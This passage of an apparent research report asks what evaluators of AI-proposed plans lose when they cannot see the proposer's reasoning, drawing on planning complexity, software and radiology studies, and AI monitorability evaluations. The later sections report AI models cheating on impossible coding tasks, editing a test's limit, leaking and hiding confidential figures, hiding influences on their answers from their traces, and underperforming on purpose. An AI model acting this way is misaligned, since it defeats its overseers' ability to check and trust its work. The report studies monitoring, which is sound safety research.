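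Lin and colleagues also studied hierarchies whose rules are templates, with blanks that the planner fills in. They found that checking a plan against such a hierarchy is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger than NP. In their construction, one task can turn into another an exponential number of times before it produces any actions, so a short plan can have a derivation too long to write out. Unless NP and PSPACE are equal, some of these plans have no witness that an evaluator could check quickly.

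### Checking that no cheaper plan exists

An evaluator may also want to know whether a plan is the best one available, as the commanders in the search-and-rescue experiment did. Lin and colleagues show that, in classical planning, confirming that no shorter plan exists is coNP-complete. Unlike with NP-complete problems, a "no" is easy to prove and a "yes" may not be. One shorter plan refutes the claim, but confirming it means ruling out every shorter plan. Seeing the plan's actions doesn't help with this, because the plan's length is the only thing about it that affects the answer.

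Mugdan, Christen and Eriksson (2023), in *Optimality Certificates for Classical Planning*, give an example with a row of lights, each with its own switch. Turning on 20 lights obviously takes 20 presses. One way to prove this is to have a program search for a plan with at most 19 presses and find none. Mugdan and colleagues show that a standard search method would have to work through more than a million combinations of lights, and each extra light would roughly double that number.

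A short argument avoids the search. The number of lights that are on never exceeds the number of presses so far, because both start at zero and each press adds at most one light. So 20 lights need at least 20 presses. Dold and colleagues' certificates have the same structure. Each describes a property of states and costs and contains proofs that it holds at the start, that no action can break it, and that it rules out reaching the goal for less than the claimed cost. A separate program checks these proofs without assuming the planner is correct.

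Producing such certificates takes extra computation. Mugdan and colleagues tested their own, earlier format on problems from past planning competitions, using two versions of A*, a standard search algorithm. The version with no estimate of the distance to the goal produced certificates for 88% of the problems it could otherwise solve within the time and memory limits, and a version with a simple estimate did so for 82%. On average, both were about ten times slower when they had to produce certificates. A checker with four hours per certificate then confirmed 98% of the first group and 86% of the second. It failed only when it ran out of time or memory, never because a certificate was faulty. Overall, about 87% and 70% of the solved problems ended with a confirmed proof.

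Proofs in the newer format may take less time to produce. Dold and colleagues show mathematically that writing the proof multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant, provided the same is true of the method A* uses to estimate the distance to the goal. They show that this condition holds for one kind of estimate, which comes from solving a simplified version of the problem in advance. They don't measure how large the constant is.

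### Hard problems and ordinary plans

NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a typical plan need not be hard to check. The hardest cases here, the guard problem and the checklists, look very little like real work because they depend on many identical actions that have no effects. Behnke and colleagues observe, about a related matching problem, that real plans usually contain only a few instances of the same task, which makes the matching easier. The seven steps of the migration plan are all different, so an evaluator could match them to an approved procedure at a glance.

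Many rules are also easy to check. If every breakdown puts its parts in a strict order, checking takes only polynomial time, and researchers have built efficient programs for this by adapting sentence-parsing methods. Brand and colleagues found that the check is also manageable if the number of separate checklists stays small. Other programs handle the general case, some by translating the question into a logic problem and passing it to a standard solver.

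The complexity results show that withholding the working can make a plan impractical to check, even for an evaluator that has all the facts and reasons perfectly. They do not show that AI evaluators routinely run out of computing power when they review bare plans. How often that happens depends on the plans. The risk seems greatest when a proposer has searched through many possibilities and reports only the result, such as a staff timetable that satisfies hundreds of constraints or a claim that no cheaper design would work. A routine plan with a few distinctive steps has much less working to withhold.

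### A witness need not be persuasive

Designers hide rationales mainly because a proposer might use them to persuade an evaluator to approve a plan. But a completed Sudoku or a team's name beside an action contains no persuasive argument. If it is wrong, it fails the check, however much the proposer wants approval. An evaluator could therefore receive witnesses like these without the surrounding argument and still avoid most of the extra checking work.

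The competition organisers made a similar distinction. They asked for each program's breakdown, which a validator could check. Some survey respondents also wanted to score programs on how often they had to backtrack during their search, but Höller and colleagues rejected this, partly because they would have had to rely on each program's report of its own search.

Checking a proposer's working step by step can also reproduce its mistakes. *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (2026), a paper about solving systems of equations, considers a witness that records each step a solver took. A checker could use it to confirm that the solver had followed its procedure, but would miss any error in the procedure itself. The paper therefore recommends leaving as many details of the solver as possible out of the witness. For the same reason, if an evaluator is supposed to fail independently of the proposer,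 it is safer to give it something to test against the problem than a full account of how the proposer reached its answer.

AI systems can produce reasoning in this form. *Lower Bound Certificates Planning* is a machine-checked version of Dold and colleagues' theory, including the proof that a valid certificate guarantees the claimed minimum cost. AI models wrote it, and Claude Fable 5 produced the later parts with little human involvement. A proof checker tests each step, so readers don't have to trust the models or find their explanations convincing. They still have to confirm that the formal statements mean what Dold and colleagues intended.

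That last task can be difficult even for a simple rule. *But It Was True When I Checked* (Oates, 2026) describes a robot that has to ship an order through a loading bay, but only if the bay is open. The robot also has to do maintenance, which closes the bay and later reopens it. In the competition's planning language, the robot may check that the bay is open, close it, load and dispatch the order, and then reopen it. This plan is valid because the condition held when the robot checked it. Under an older reading, the plan is invalid because the condition must hold immediately before the first shipping action. In Oates's formal version, which has five actions, all 30 possible orderings are valid in the competition language, but 11 are invalid under the older reading. A perfect witness would show only that the plan satisfies the rule as written. An evaluator has to know why the bay was supposed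 to be open to notice that the rule allows the robot to ship through a closed one.

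## What do human reviewers lose without reasons and context?

Some experiments test whether people judge better when they know the reasons behind what they are judging. The ones closest to plan review come from software engineering. A software design is a set of decisions about how to build a system, and like a plan, it can outlive the conditions its designers assumed. Doctors disagree about whether radiologists should know a patient's history when they read a scan, so radiology offers more experiments on that narrower question.

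### Inheriting a software design

In software engineering, a design's rationale is the reasoning behind it, including the alternatives and trade-offs the designers considered. *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (Falessi, Cantone and Becker, 2006) tested whether having the rationale helps people who inherit a design after the requirements have changed.

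Their participants were 50 master's students in Rome, most of whom had some experience at software companies. Each student took over two design decisions for an imaginary hospital system whose original designers had left. For one decision, the student saw the old requirements, the new requirements and the option the designers had chosen. For the other, the student also saw the rationale. The first condition resembles blind review, because the student saw the task and the chosen action but no reasons. The researchers balanced which decisions came with a rationale and which condition came first.

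The rationale consisted largely of scores for how important each goal was and how well each option met it. An option's total was the sum, across goals, of importance multiplied by fit. Suppose the designers had to choose how staff log in on a handheld device, and rated security 4 for importance and battery life 1. A fingerprint reader scored 5 for security and 2 for battery life, and a password scored 3 and 5, so the fingerprint reader won by 22 to 17. If the hospital then moves to a smaller device and the importance of battery life rises to 3, the password wins by 27 to 26. Without the scores, a student has to work out what the designers were trading off instead of just changing one number.

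Students made the correct decision 86% of the time with the rationale and 64% without it (p = 0.025, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 40 if the rationale made no difference). On one of the ten decisions, no student chose correctly without the rationale. Decisions took an average of 11 minutes with the rationale and 10 without, not a significant difference, so students who lacked the reasons didn't spend longer working them out.

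The students then met in teams of five to reconsider their decisions. Teams were correct 67% of the time with the rationale and 11% without it (p = 0.022), a much wider gap than for individuals. Much of the widening probably comes from the scoring, because Falessi and colleagues treated a team's five related decisions as one, which apparently counted as correct only if all five were. If five people each have an independent 64% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.64⁵, or about 11%. That matches the result without the rationale, which is what we would expect if discussion had corrected nothing. The same calculation for 86%, the individual rate with the rationale, gives 47%, so the teams that had the rationale did better than their members' individual results would suggest. Colleagues may need to see the reasons for a choice before they can correct it, but the analysis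 covered only nine teams.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. The researchers had no independent answer key, so they defined the correct option as the one participants chose most often, and noted that they also judged it the most useful. Since the rationale scored options by usefulness, it may have led students towards the answer the researchers would also have calculated. The researchers also excluded eight students and one team for rounding their recorded times, although rounding a time doesn't make a decision less informative. Every participant had 11 hours of training, including a full trial of the experiment, so they were unusually well prepared to use this kind of documentation.

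An earlier experiment, from 2000, had more mixed results. Researchers gave 17 people from industry and universities realistic changes to make to two complex systems, and tested whether a design rationale helped them predict what each change would affect. People with the rationale were significantly faster and more often correct for one system, but the results for the other were inconclusive. The rationales were written after the fact, which may matter for AI plans because an AI can also write its reasons after choosing its actions.

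Two further experiments, published in 2014, measured how well people understood a software architecture with and without a record of the decisions behind it. The record significantly improved understanding in one experiment and in a pooled analysis of both. It did not change how long people took, and it helped experienced participants more than inexperienced ones.

### Which parts of the rationale readers wanted

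None of these experiments gave one group the facts and another the arguments, so they can't show which part of a rationale accounts for their results. Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten (2008), in *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation*, asked readers which parts they needed. Fifty students used full or shortened rationales for five activities, including checking a design as a reviewer would. After each activity, they rated 13 categories of information as useless, optional or required.

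On average across the five activities, 91% of students rated a statement of the problem as required. The figure was 74% for the related requirements, 72% for the alternatives considered, 67% for the argument for the choice, and only 49% for assumptions. However, students rated assumptions as required significantly more often when checking a design than when looking for mistakes in the original designers' knowledge of the options or the requirements. The ratings for arguments and alternatives did not differ significantly between activities.

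These are opinions about usefulness, and they may undervalue assumptions in particular. People tend not to notice a missing assumption until it fails, as with Dewar's restaurant guest, who might not like seafood. Falessi and colleagues estimated that writers could save about half their effort by including only the categories that more than half of readers required for a given activity. A writer who applied that rule to the overall averages instead would exclude assumptions by a narrow margin.

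Documenting decisions takes human designers considerable effort. In a training session for the 2006 experiment, documenting a decision from scratch took an average of 17 minutes, longer than the students later took to make one. Updating the record after a change took three minutes. An AI can write a rationale with far less effort, so for AI plans the main burden is likely to be the time evaluators spend reading it.

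### Radiologists and the patient's history

A radiologist normally receives a scan with a request from the referring doctor, who may describe the patient's symptoms and history, suggest a diagnosis, or ask a specific question. The request mostly gives context and contains little argument for any conclusion. In a typical experiment on the effect of this information, the same radiologists read the same images twice, weeks or months apart, with more information on one occasion.

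*The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, 16 of which measured accuracy. Its results below show how much the effect varies. Some studies measured the area under the ROC curve, a score that reflects both correct detections and false alarms. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1.

| Images and year | Cases and readers | Information varied | Effect |
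|---|---|---|---|
| Limb X-rays, 1992 | 50 cases, 7 readers | Exact location of symptoms | Accuracy rose from 72% to 80% (p < 0.001) |
| Various X-rays, 1992 | 109 cases, 8 readers | Request and patient's chart | ROC area rose from 0.75 to 0.84 (p < 0.02) |
| Foot X-rays, 2014 | 226 cases, 7 readers | Drawing of where it hurt | Readers detected 73% of subtle fractures, up from 67% (p < 0.001) |
| Head CT scans, 1983 | 89 cases, 4 readers | All available clinical information | Accuracy rose by 3.3% (p < 0.05) |
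| Chest X-rays, 1990 | 247 cases, 5 readers | General clinical history | No significant change |
| Head CT scans for stroke, 1996 | 45 cases, 6 readers | Side of the body affected | No significant change |
| Children's chest X-rays, 1993 | 50 cases, 4 readers | History that did or did not suggest bronchiolitis | More false positives and slightly worse performance overall |

Castillo and colleagues conclude that clinical information improves accuracy overall, as did Loy and Irwig (2004) in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*. But the studies had a median quality score of only 4 out of 9, and just one had a control group. Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?* reports on another review, in which some studies showed a benefit and others showed bias that raised the false-positive rate.

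Even where information helps, the gain may be small. Brady (2018), in *Radiology reporting*, describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which five experienced radiologists read a mix of normal and abnormal X-rays without clinical information, then again with it five months later. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Brady gives no significance test, and cites the result as a reason to think people may overestimate the harm of missing information. Some of the gain could also reflect familiarity with the images, since the radiologists had already seen them once.

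A study of cancer patients found a larger effect. Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022), in *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, asked three radiologists to look for tumours in CT scans of 84 patients, 20 of whom had no active cancer. The radiologists read the scans without clinical information and then, at least three months later, with the information from the original request. The researchers removed any suspected diagnosis from the request, so the radiologists saw facts about the patient but not the referring doctor's conclusion. Overall accuracy in detecting the primary tumour rose from 77% to 87% (p = 0.01).

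The least experienced reader gained the most.

| Reader's experience | Accuracy without information | Accuracy with information | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 85% | 92% | 0.15 |
| 10 years | 77% | 83% | 0.33 |
| 1 year | 70% | 86% | 0.02 |

With the clinical information, a resident with one year's experience did about as well as a radiologist with 15 years' experience did without it. There was only one resident, though, so the result may have had more to do with that person than with experience. The information helped less with other findings. Accuracy in detecting cancer that had spread rose from 80% to 85% for the lymph nodes and from 85% to 86% for spread through the blood, but neither change was significant. The detection rate for liver tumours fell from 74% to 70%, which could easily be chance.

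### When context misleads, or comes too late

The bronchiolitis result in the table shows that context can do harm. The X-rays were ambiguous, and radiologists reported more signs of disease in the normal ones when the history suggested disease. In a small 1981 experiment by Doubilet and Herman, which Castillo and colleagues also review, a suggestive history raised the share of abnormalities that readers detected from 38% to 84%. But readers also reported nine abnormalities that were not there, all of them suggested by the history. In a 2000 study by Leslie, Jones and Goddard, five of the CT requests contained incorrect information, and in three of those cases the report became less accurate after the radiologist read the request. These experiments only touch on the larger question of whether a rationale can still help when it may mislead.

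As a compromise, an evaluator could judge a plan blind and then see the reasons, but an experiment by Berbaum and colleagues (1994) suggests that this may give up much of the benefit. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens. The area under the ROC curve was 0.675 with no history and 0.745 when readers received the history before looking. When they received it only after looking, the area was 0.693, which was not significantly better than with no history. The history seems to have helped mainly by directing the search. An evaluator of a written plan might keep more of the benefit if it rereads the plan in light of the reasons.

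Knowing the purpose of a review had the largest effects. In a 2010 study of 79 neck scans, none of six radiologists described the arteries that run through the vertebrae until the request asked about them, and then all six did. In a 2012 study of children with feeding tubes, reports gave the position of the tube's tip in 95% of cases when the request asked for it, but in only four of 13 when it didn't. People naturally answer a question more often when someone asks it, but the arteries and tubes were visible in the images all along, and the radiologists left them out because they did not know these details mattered.

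*New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* warns that a simple comparison may show prior information improving a test when it makes things worse. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two equally likely diagnoses. The patient's history points to the right one 80% of the time. A radiologist who sees only the scan is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to those in the history. If the radiologist sees the history and repeats what it suggests, their accuracy appears to improve from 70% to 80%, even though their reading now adds nothing to the history.

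But the doctor already had the history and has learned nothing new. If the radiologist had read the scan blind, the reading would have agreed with the history 62% of the time, and the two would have been right in 90% of those cases. If they had disagreed, the doctor would have known to order more tests. Designers hope to preserve this independence when they hide a proposer's rationale from an evaluator. The paper therefore proposes comparing the combined accuracy of the history and the reading under both arrangements, which neither Tudor nor Schön and colleagues did.

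The objection is weaker for the software experiment, because the students' decisions were the end product and nobody combined them with the rationale afterwards. For AI plans, its strength depends on how the evaluator uses the rationale. An evaluator adds information about whether a plan is sound when it tests the rationale against other evidence, but not when it merely repeats the rationale, because the plan already reflects its proposer's reasoning.

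### How the losses compare

The software students lost more than most of the radiologists did. A rationale cut their share of wrong individual decisions from 36% to 14%, a reduction of about 60%. Clinical information removed about 40% of the errors in detecting primary tumours, 30% in the limb X-rays and 13% in Tudor's experiment. The difference may reflect how the software researchers defined a correct answer. It may also arise because a scan contains much of the evidence needed to judge it, whereas a design decision shows almost none of the trade-offs behind it. Plans probably resemble designs more than scans in this respect, although reviewers would have less to guess if a plan's steps were familiar.

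Findings from the two fields differ on who loses most. The resident gained more from clinical information than the senior radiologists did, whereas in the 2014 software experiments the experienced participants gained more. The kind of information could explain the difference. Knowing that a patient has been coughing blood might help a novice decide where to look, while an expert may search the lungs thoroughly anyway. People can use a record of architectural decisions only if they understand the alternatives it describes, which takes experience. But the evidence for either pattern is thin, and one of the 1992 X-ray studies found that readers at various levels of experience benefited.

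Radiology provides the better evidence that facts can help without any argument. The location of a pain is a fact, and the cancer study showed a gain even after the researchers had removed the suspected diagnoses. Two of Berbaum's experiments come closer to testing the effect of a claim, because radiologists received a tentative diagnosis before reading chest X-rays. Castillo and colleagues excluded one from their synthesis for its poor quality. In the other, from 1988, the diagnosis helped radiologists find complex lesions, though only by a lenient standard of significance (p < 0.1), and did not help them find simple nodules.

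The software results suggest that some reasons help too. Students in both conditions of the 2006 experiment knew the requirements, so the rationale mainly added the designers' priorities, the alternatives and how well each one met the goals. These are partly facts about the options and partly judgements, and they are easy to inspect because a reader who thinks a score is wrong can change it and recalculate. None of the experiments tested a persuasive essay in favour of a choice, which is the part of a rationale that designers of blind review most want to remove.

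### Differences from reviewing AI plans

The samples are small, with 42 students and nine teams left in the main software analysis and three radiologists in the cancer study. Students are also an imperfect substitute for professional reviewers, who may supply many of the missing reasons from experience. The students revised a decision and the radiologists reported what they saw, but no one in these experiments decided whether to approve a plan. The results therefore do not show how many good plans reviewers would reject, or how many bad ones they would approve, without the rationale.

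The people who supplied the information also had no reason to mislead. The software researchers prepared the rationales themselves, and the referring doctors wanted a correct diagnosis. The doctors could be mistaken, as the incorrect CT requests show, but they gained nothing from persuading a radiologist. An AI proposer rewarded in training for getting plans approved could have an incentive to mislead.

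Radiologists also usually know more about reading scans than the person who gives them the context, so they can look at the image and see that the suspected diagnosis doesn't fit. Evaluators of AI plans may instead understand the task less well than the AI does. The AI's reasons could then be more useful than those in the experiments, because evaluators would work out fewer of them on their own, or less useful, because evaluators could check fewer of them.

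## What do AI reviewers lose when they see only actions?

Experiments on human reviewers tend to be small because people are slow and expensive to recruit. AI reviewers can work through many more cases, and researchers can change exactly what each one sees. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that use AI reviewers, covering 24 task settings. In each, one AI model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The research paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

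The evaluations compare three monitors on the same work to show what an AI reviewer loses without the reasoning trace. An action-only monitor sees everything except the trace, another sees only the trace, and a third sees everything.

OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated. It depends on both the model being monitored and the model monitoring it, because a trace may leave out the relevant information or present it in a form that the monitor fails to interpret.

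### Three kinds of test

An intervention test changes one thing about the model's situation, and the monitor must judge whether the change affected the answer. In one set of health queries, the change concerns the patient's opinion. Suppose a model usually diagnoses a migraine from a list of symptoms, but diagnoses a sinus infection more often when the patient says they suspect one. The monitor can't tell from the words "sinus infection" alone whether the model relied on the symptoms or on the patient's opinion.

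A process test uses problems that have only a few valid routes to the answer. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor looks for evidence of the steps the model took. Some of the problems come from physics. A much simplified example would be to ask how fast a stone is moving after it has fallen 20 metres. A model could equate the potential energy the stone loses with the kinetic energy it gains, or use the equations for constant acceleration. Both methods give about 20 metres per second, so the monitor can't tell from the answer which one the model used.

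In an outcome-property test, researchers use tasks where they can tell from the result whether the model did a certain thing, then ask the monitor whether it did. For instance, the model might receive a programming task that is meant to be impossible. If its program passes all the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

### How the score works

A monitor's score is its true positive rate times its true negative rate. The first is the share it flags of the cases that have the property, and the second is the share it leaves unflagged of the cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

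A monitor that flips a coin gets half of each group right, so it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it flags a random share q of cases, it scores q × (1 − q), which is never more than 0.25. A monitor that scores above 0.25 over many cases must be using some of the information it is given.

Multiplying the rates also gives a monitor no credit for always returning the same verdict. If a model cheats in 5% of cases, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time, but its score is 0 × 1 = 0. The process tests count only the true positive rate because they have no clear negatives. A model with the wrong answer may have chosen a valid method and made an arithmetic mistake. A coin flip would therefore score 0.5 on these tests.

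Nobody can tell whether the patient's opinion caused any particular diagnosis, so intervention tests must also estimate the minimum share of diagnoses it caused. Suppose the model diagnoses a sinus infection in 20% of runs without the opinion and in 50% of runs with it, an increase of 30 percentage points. If the opinion never pushes the model away from that diagnosis, it must have caused at least 30/50, or 60%, of the sinus diagnoses in the runs that include it. A monitor gets a full score for its true positive rate if it attributes at least 60% of those diagnoses to the opinion, whichever ones it picks.

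This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it lets a monitor score well without identifying which individual answers the opinion changed. An evaluator deciding whether to approve a particular plan needs to know about that plan.

### What the trace adds

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. This held even when the monitors reading the trace could not see the actions.

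*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) makes a similar comparison using open-weight models, which answered questions that came with a misleading hint. When the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint's influence, the answer failed to mention it 55.4% of the time, so a monitor reading only the answer would have missed those cases. For two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, it would have missed over 90%, although some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers were cut short. Models mentioned the hint in the answer but not in the trace in only 0.5% of cases, so reading the answers as well as the traces would have revealed almost no additional mentions of the hint. The traces were incomplete too, since 11.8% of the influenced cases mentioned the hint in neither place.

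Asking a model to explain its answer does not always give reviewers the reasoning they are missing. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) examines models that pass their internal state through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation before writing each word. The prompts contained a cue that could influence the answer and asked for a brief explanation. In several examples from a small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the final response became shorter as the number of passes rose and no longer connected the answer to the cue, although the reasoning trace still did so explicitly. These are selected examples, but they fit the overall scores, which were much lower for monitors that saw only actions than for monitors that saw the trace.

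### More reasoning, more checking and more questions

Models that reason for longer are generally easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a range of models and compared them at matched levels of ability in maths, science and coding. The initial training of the largest used about 100 times as much computation as that of the smallest. A small model that reasons at length can do about as well as a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning trace reveals more. It also uses more computation and may be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well, so some differences between sizes may be due to chance.

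A designer could also use the extra computation for the monitor. More capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models did better as monitors when they reasoned for longer. When the model under review was o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, withholding the trace lowered the monitor's starting score and reduced how much the score improved with extra reasoning.

That pattern makes sense if actions leave out facts as well as reasoning steps. A monitor that reasons for longer can redo a calculation, but it can't deduce that a patient's opinion swayed the model if nothing in the answer visibly depends on that opinion. Similarly, an evaluator can't work out just by thinking whether someone tested a backup last night. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and the result may partly reflect the particular tasks used.

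Reviewers can also ask the model about its work afterwards. OpenAI kept the original task, trace and answer in view and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had made meaningful use of a hint or had done "something sketchy". Averaged over four of its reasoning models, these questions made such behaviour easier to detect, especially when the model had originally reasoned briefly. Asking repeatedly helped further.

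Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning that the follow-up questions prompted. The monitor gained less from seeing the model's reply alone than from seeing the reply and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming with the user. The researchers tried only a few kinds of question and describe the results as preliminary.

### When the trace reveals little

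A reasoning trace is most informative about work that the model can't do without writing it down, and some behaviour leaves few signs there. In OpenAI's tests, monitors did very badly on Scruples, a task that checks whether models change a judgement to please the user. Simple dishonesty can also be hard to find, because an agent whose search tool has stopped working may not reason about whether to lie before it reports that it completed the search.

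The amount of such work is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the difficulty of maths competition problems that a model could solve 50% of the time without writing any reasoning. It expressed difficulty in minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The Institute notes that the second figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

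The same system card reports a new round of the monitorability tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. Monitors that could read the trace still did substantially better than action-only monitors. But the gap between them changed, because Astra's trace now revealed less and its actions and answers revealed more.

| What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, with a smaller gap for long traces |
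| Actions and final answer only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline came from traces getting shorter, with more of them empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the decline largely disappeared when the researchers compared traces of the same length, but it remained in the health queries that involve a patient's opinion. There, the opinion shifted Astra's diagnoses, but the reasons in the trace looked independent of it, so an evaluator who read them would have had no sign that the opinion mattered.

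Astra's final answers in the same health test cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did, which explains some of the higher action-only score. OpenAI regards this as a real improvement. The change also means that the pattern in the open-weight models, whose answers almost never revealed more than their traces, may not hold for every model.

Other gains were less meaningful. In one task, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding the leak. In the impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly accused the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, more often, which lowered its score. A change in the score can therefore come from the model's honesty, its competence or the monitor's mistakes, and only reading individual cases shows which.

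OpenAI expects the general decline in monitorability to continue, concluding in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The study finds that models which predict text better before reasoning training can also do more without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The study treats these abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

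If so, reading a trace will probably help reviewers less, but they still won't be able to recover the missing information from the actions. A plan may rest on just as many assumptions when the model doesn't write out its reasoning.

### How far to trust the tests

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) released most of the datasets and the code that computes the score, leaving out some tests that rely on private or restricted data. They also corrected a flaw in how they had scored the intervention tests.

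For each problem, the researchers ran the model 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Their original method kept every problem on which the behaviour was more common with the change. But even when a change has no real effect, the behaviour will be more common with it about half the time by chance. The monitor then has to find evidence of an influence that did not exist, so its failure does not reflect a flaw in the monitor or the model.

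The new method randomly assigns 60% of the runs to deciding whether the effect is large enough to be credible, and the other 40% to scoring the monitor. Chance results that get a problem into the test then can't also inflate the estimate used for scoring. In one test, monitors had seemed to get worse at noticing deliberate wrong answers as a model's training progressed, but this decline disappeared under the new method. Late in training, the model hardly ever gave wrong answers deliberately, so there was too little to measure.

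The correction makes each remaining case more trustworthy but leaves fewer cases. With three sizes of a DeepSeek model and three collections of maths and science questions, only 3% to 24% of the questions passed the new filter on average. Different questions also pass for different models, so two models' scores may differ because of how openly the models reason or simply because they faced different questions.

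Another problem with the outcome-property tests is deciding what counts as cheating. Some of the impossible coding tasks require a program shorter than a limit, which the researchers set by dividing the length of a known solution by a random number. In one task, the known solution had 1,317 characters and the limit was 96. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program of 93 characters. The test would have labelled this program a cheat, because it counts any program that passes a supposedly impossible task as cheating.

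In another task, the known solution was 456 characters long, but the limit was 20. The model decided that such a low limit had to be a mistake, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and solved the problem. Some engineers would call this cheating, and others would call it a sensible correction that the model should have checked with the user. The right judgment depends largely on whether the model had good grounds for thinking the limit was a mistake, but the edit looks the same either way. When a reviewer narrowed the definition of cheating to exclude genuine solutions and well-argued changes of this kind, the monitor's score on the length-limit tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

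That is a problem for the test, but it also shows what action-only monitors lack. They can see that a model changed a limit, but they may not be able to tell that it assumed the limit was a typo. A person would want to confirm or correct that assumption.

### Who gets to read the trace

Developers can usually read their own models' full traces, but outside evaluators often can't. Some developers provide only a summary. When OpenAI compared its models with other companies' models in 2025, it used three whose full traces were available: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a version of DeepSeek R1, and Kimi K2 Thinking. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes, but the most capable models are not open-weight.

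Evaluators' access to reasoning traces was still uneven in September 2026. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety organisation Apollo Research had three days to test the model and could read its full trace on two of them. Apollo had no access to the trace of Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 to compare how often the possibility of being in a test came up in the models' reasoning.

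The AI Security Institute planned to monitor Astra in cybersecurity tests by reading the summaries that OpenAI provides to ordinary API users. Some summaries were missing, including up to 80% of them on long simulated tasks. The Institute warned that this could undermine monitoring that relies on summaries.

Even a complete set of summaries may omit what an evaluator needs. A summary of a long trace might record that the model checked the database for other users and found none, but leave out that the model looked at only 30 days of logs. An organisation that buys plans from an outside provider may therefore have to ask for a written rationale, whatever it thinks of traces.

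### From monitoring behaviour to judging plans

The monitors in these tests mostly assessed what a model had done and why. An evaluator of a plan wants to know whether the plan is good, which can be a very different question. For example, a monitor may detect that a patient's opinion influenced a diagnosis, but that doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right, because the patient's opinion may be correct.

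The two questions overlap when an influence on the proposer reveals an assumption the plan depends on. In the migration plan, a trace might show that a passing remark by the user led the proposer to believe that only the shop's own software read the old column. The belief may still be true, but the evaluator would know that nobody had checked it. A search of the database's logs could settle the matter before anyone deletes the column.

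The process tests are less relevant, because an evaluator who can simulate a plan may not need to know how the proposer came up with it. The proposer's method matters more when the evaluator must also confirm that the plan follows a permitted procedure or that the proposer considered cheaper options.

Evaluators of plans also have less to go on than the action-only monitors did. Those monitors could usually see the results of the model's actions, such as error messages and failed tests, but a plan that nobody has carried out has no results yet. The monitors could also see any explanation in the model's final answer, which strict blind review would hide. These differences suggest that the tests could understate what a blind evaluator loses, although the monitors' questions about hidden influences may be harder than many questions about plans.

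OpenAI says its evaluations indicate that action-only monitoring would flag highly destructive actions in many severe cases. Such monitoring has much more difficulty with a model that does poor work on purpose, since deliberate and honest failure can produce the same actions. Whether the failure was deliberate matters less to an evaluator judging a single plan, because a bad plan is bad either way, but it matters when the evaluator has to decide whether to trust the same proposer's next plan.

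The tests also compare actions with a trace, which is not a rationale written for review. Guan and colleagues point out that a trace can be useful without being complete. A model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows basic arithmetic will still follow the rest. A rationale leaves out far more than a trace does, which gives the proposer more control over what the evaluator learns.

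OpenAI's training is meant to avoid punishing the model for anything in its reasoning trace. Rationales would not have this protection if proposers were rewarded for getting plans approved. The model's replies to the follow-up questions give some idea of the difference between a trace and a rationale. A reply resembles a short rationale because the model writes it for someone who wants to know about its work. The replies alone helped monitors, but less than the reasoning behind them did.

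## What does it cost to rebuild the reasoning, or to reject plans without it?

An evaluator that gets neither a reasoning trace nor a written rationale can still try to work out the reasons behind a plan. If it fails or doesn't try, it can refuse to approve what it cannot justify. Hiding the rationale makes sense only if the evaluator can do at least one of these without too much effort or loss.

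### Looking for the condition that matters

In the backup example, with 70% of plans sound, the answer was worth 7 points to the evaluator, minus 1 point for looking it up. But the evaluator knew which record to look up only because the rationale named it.

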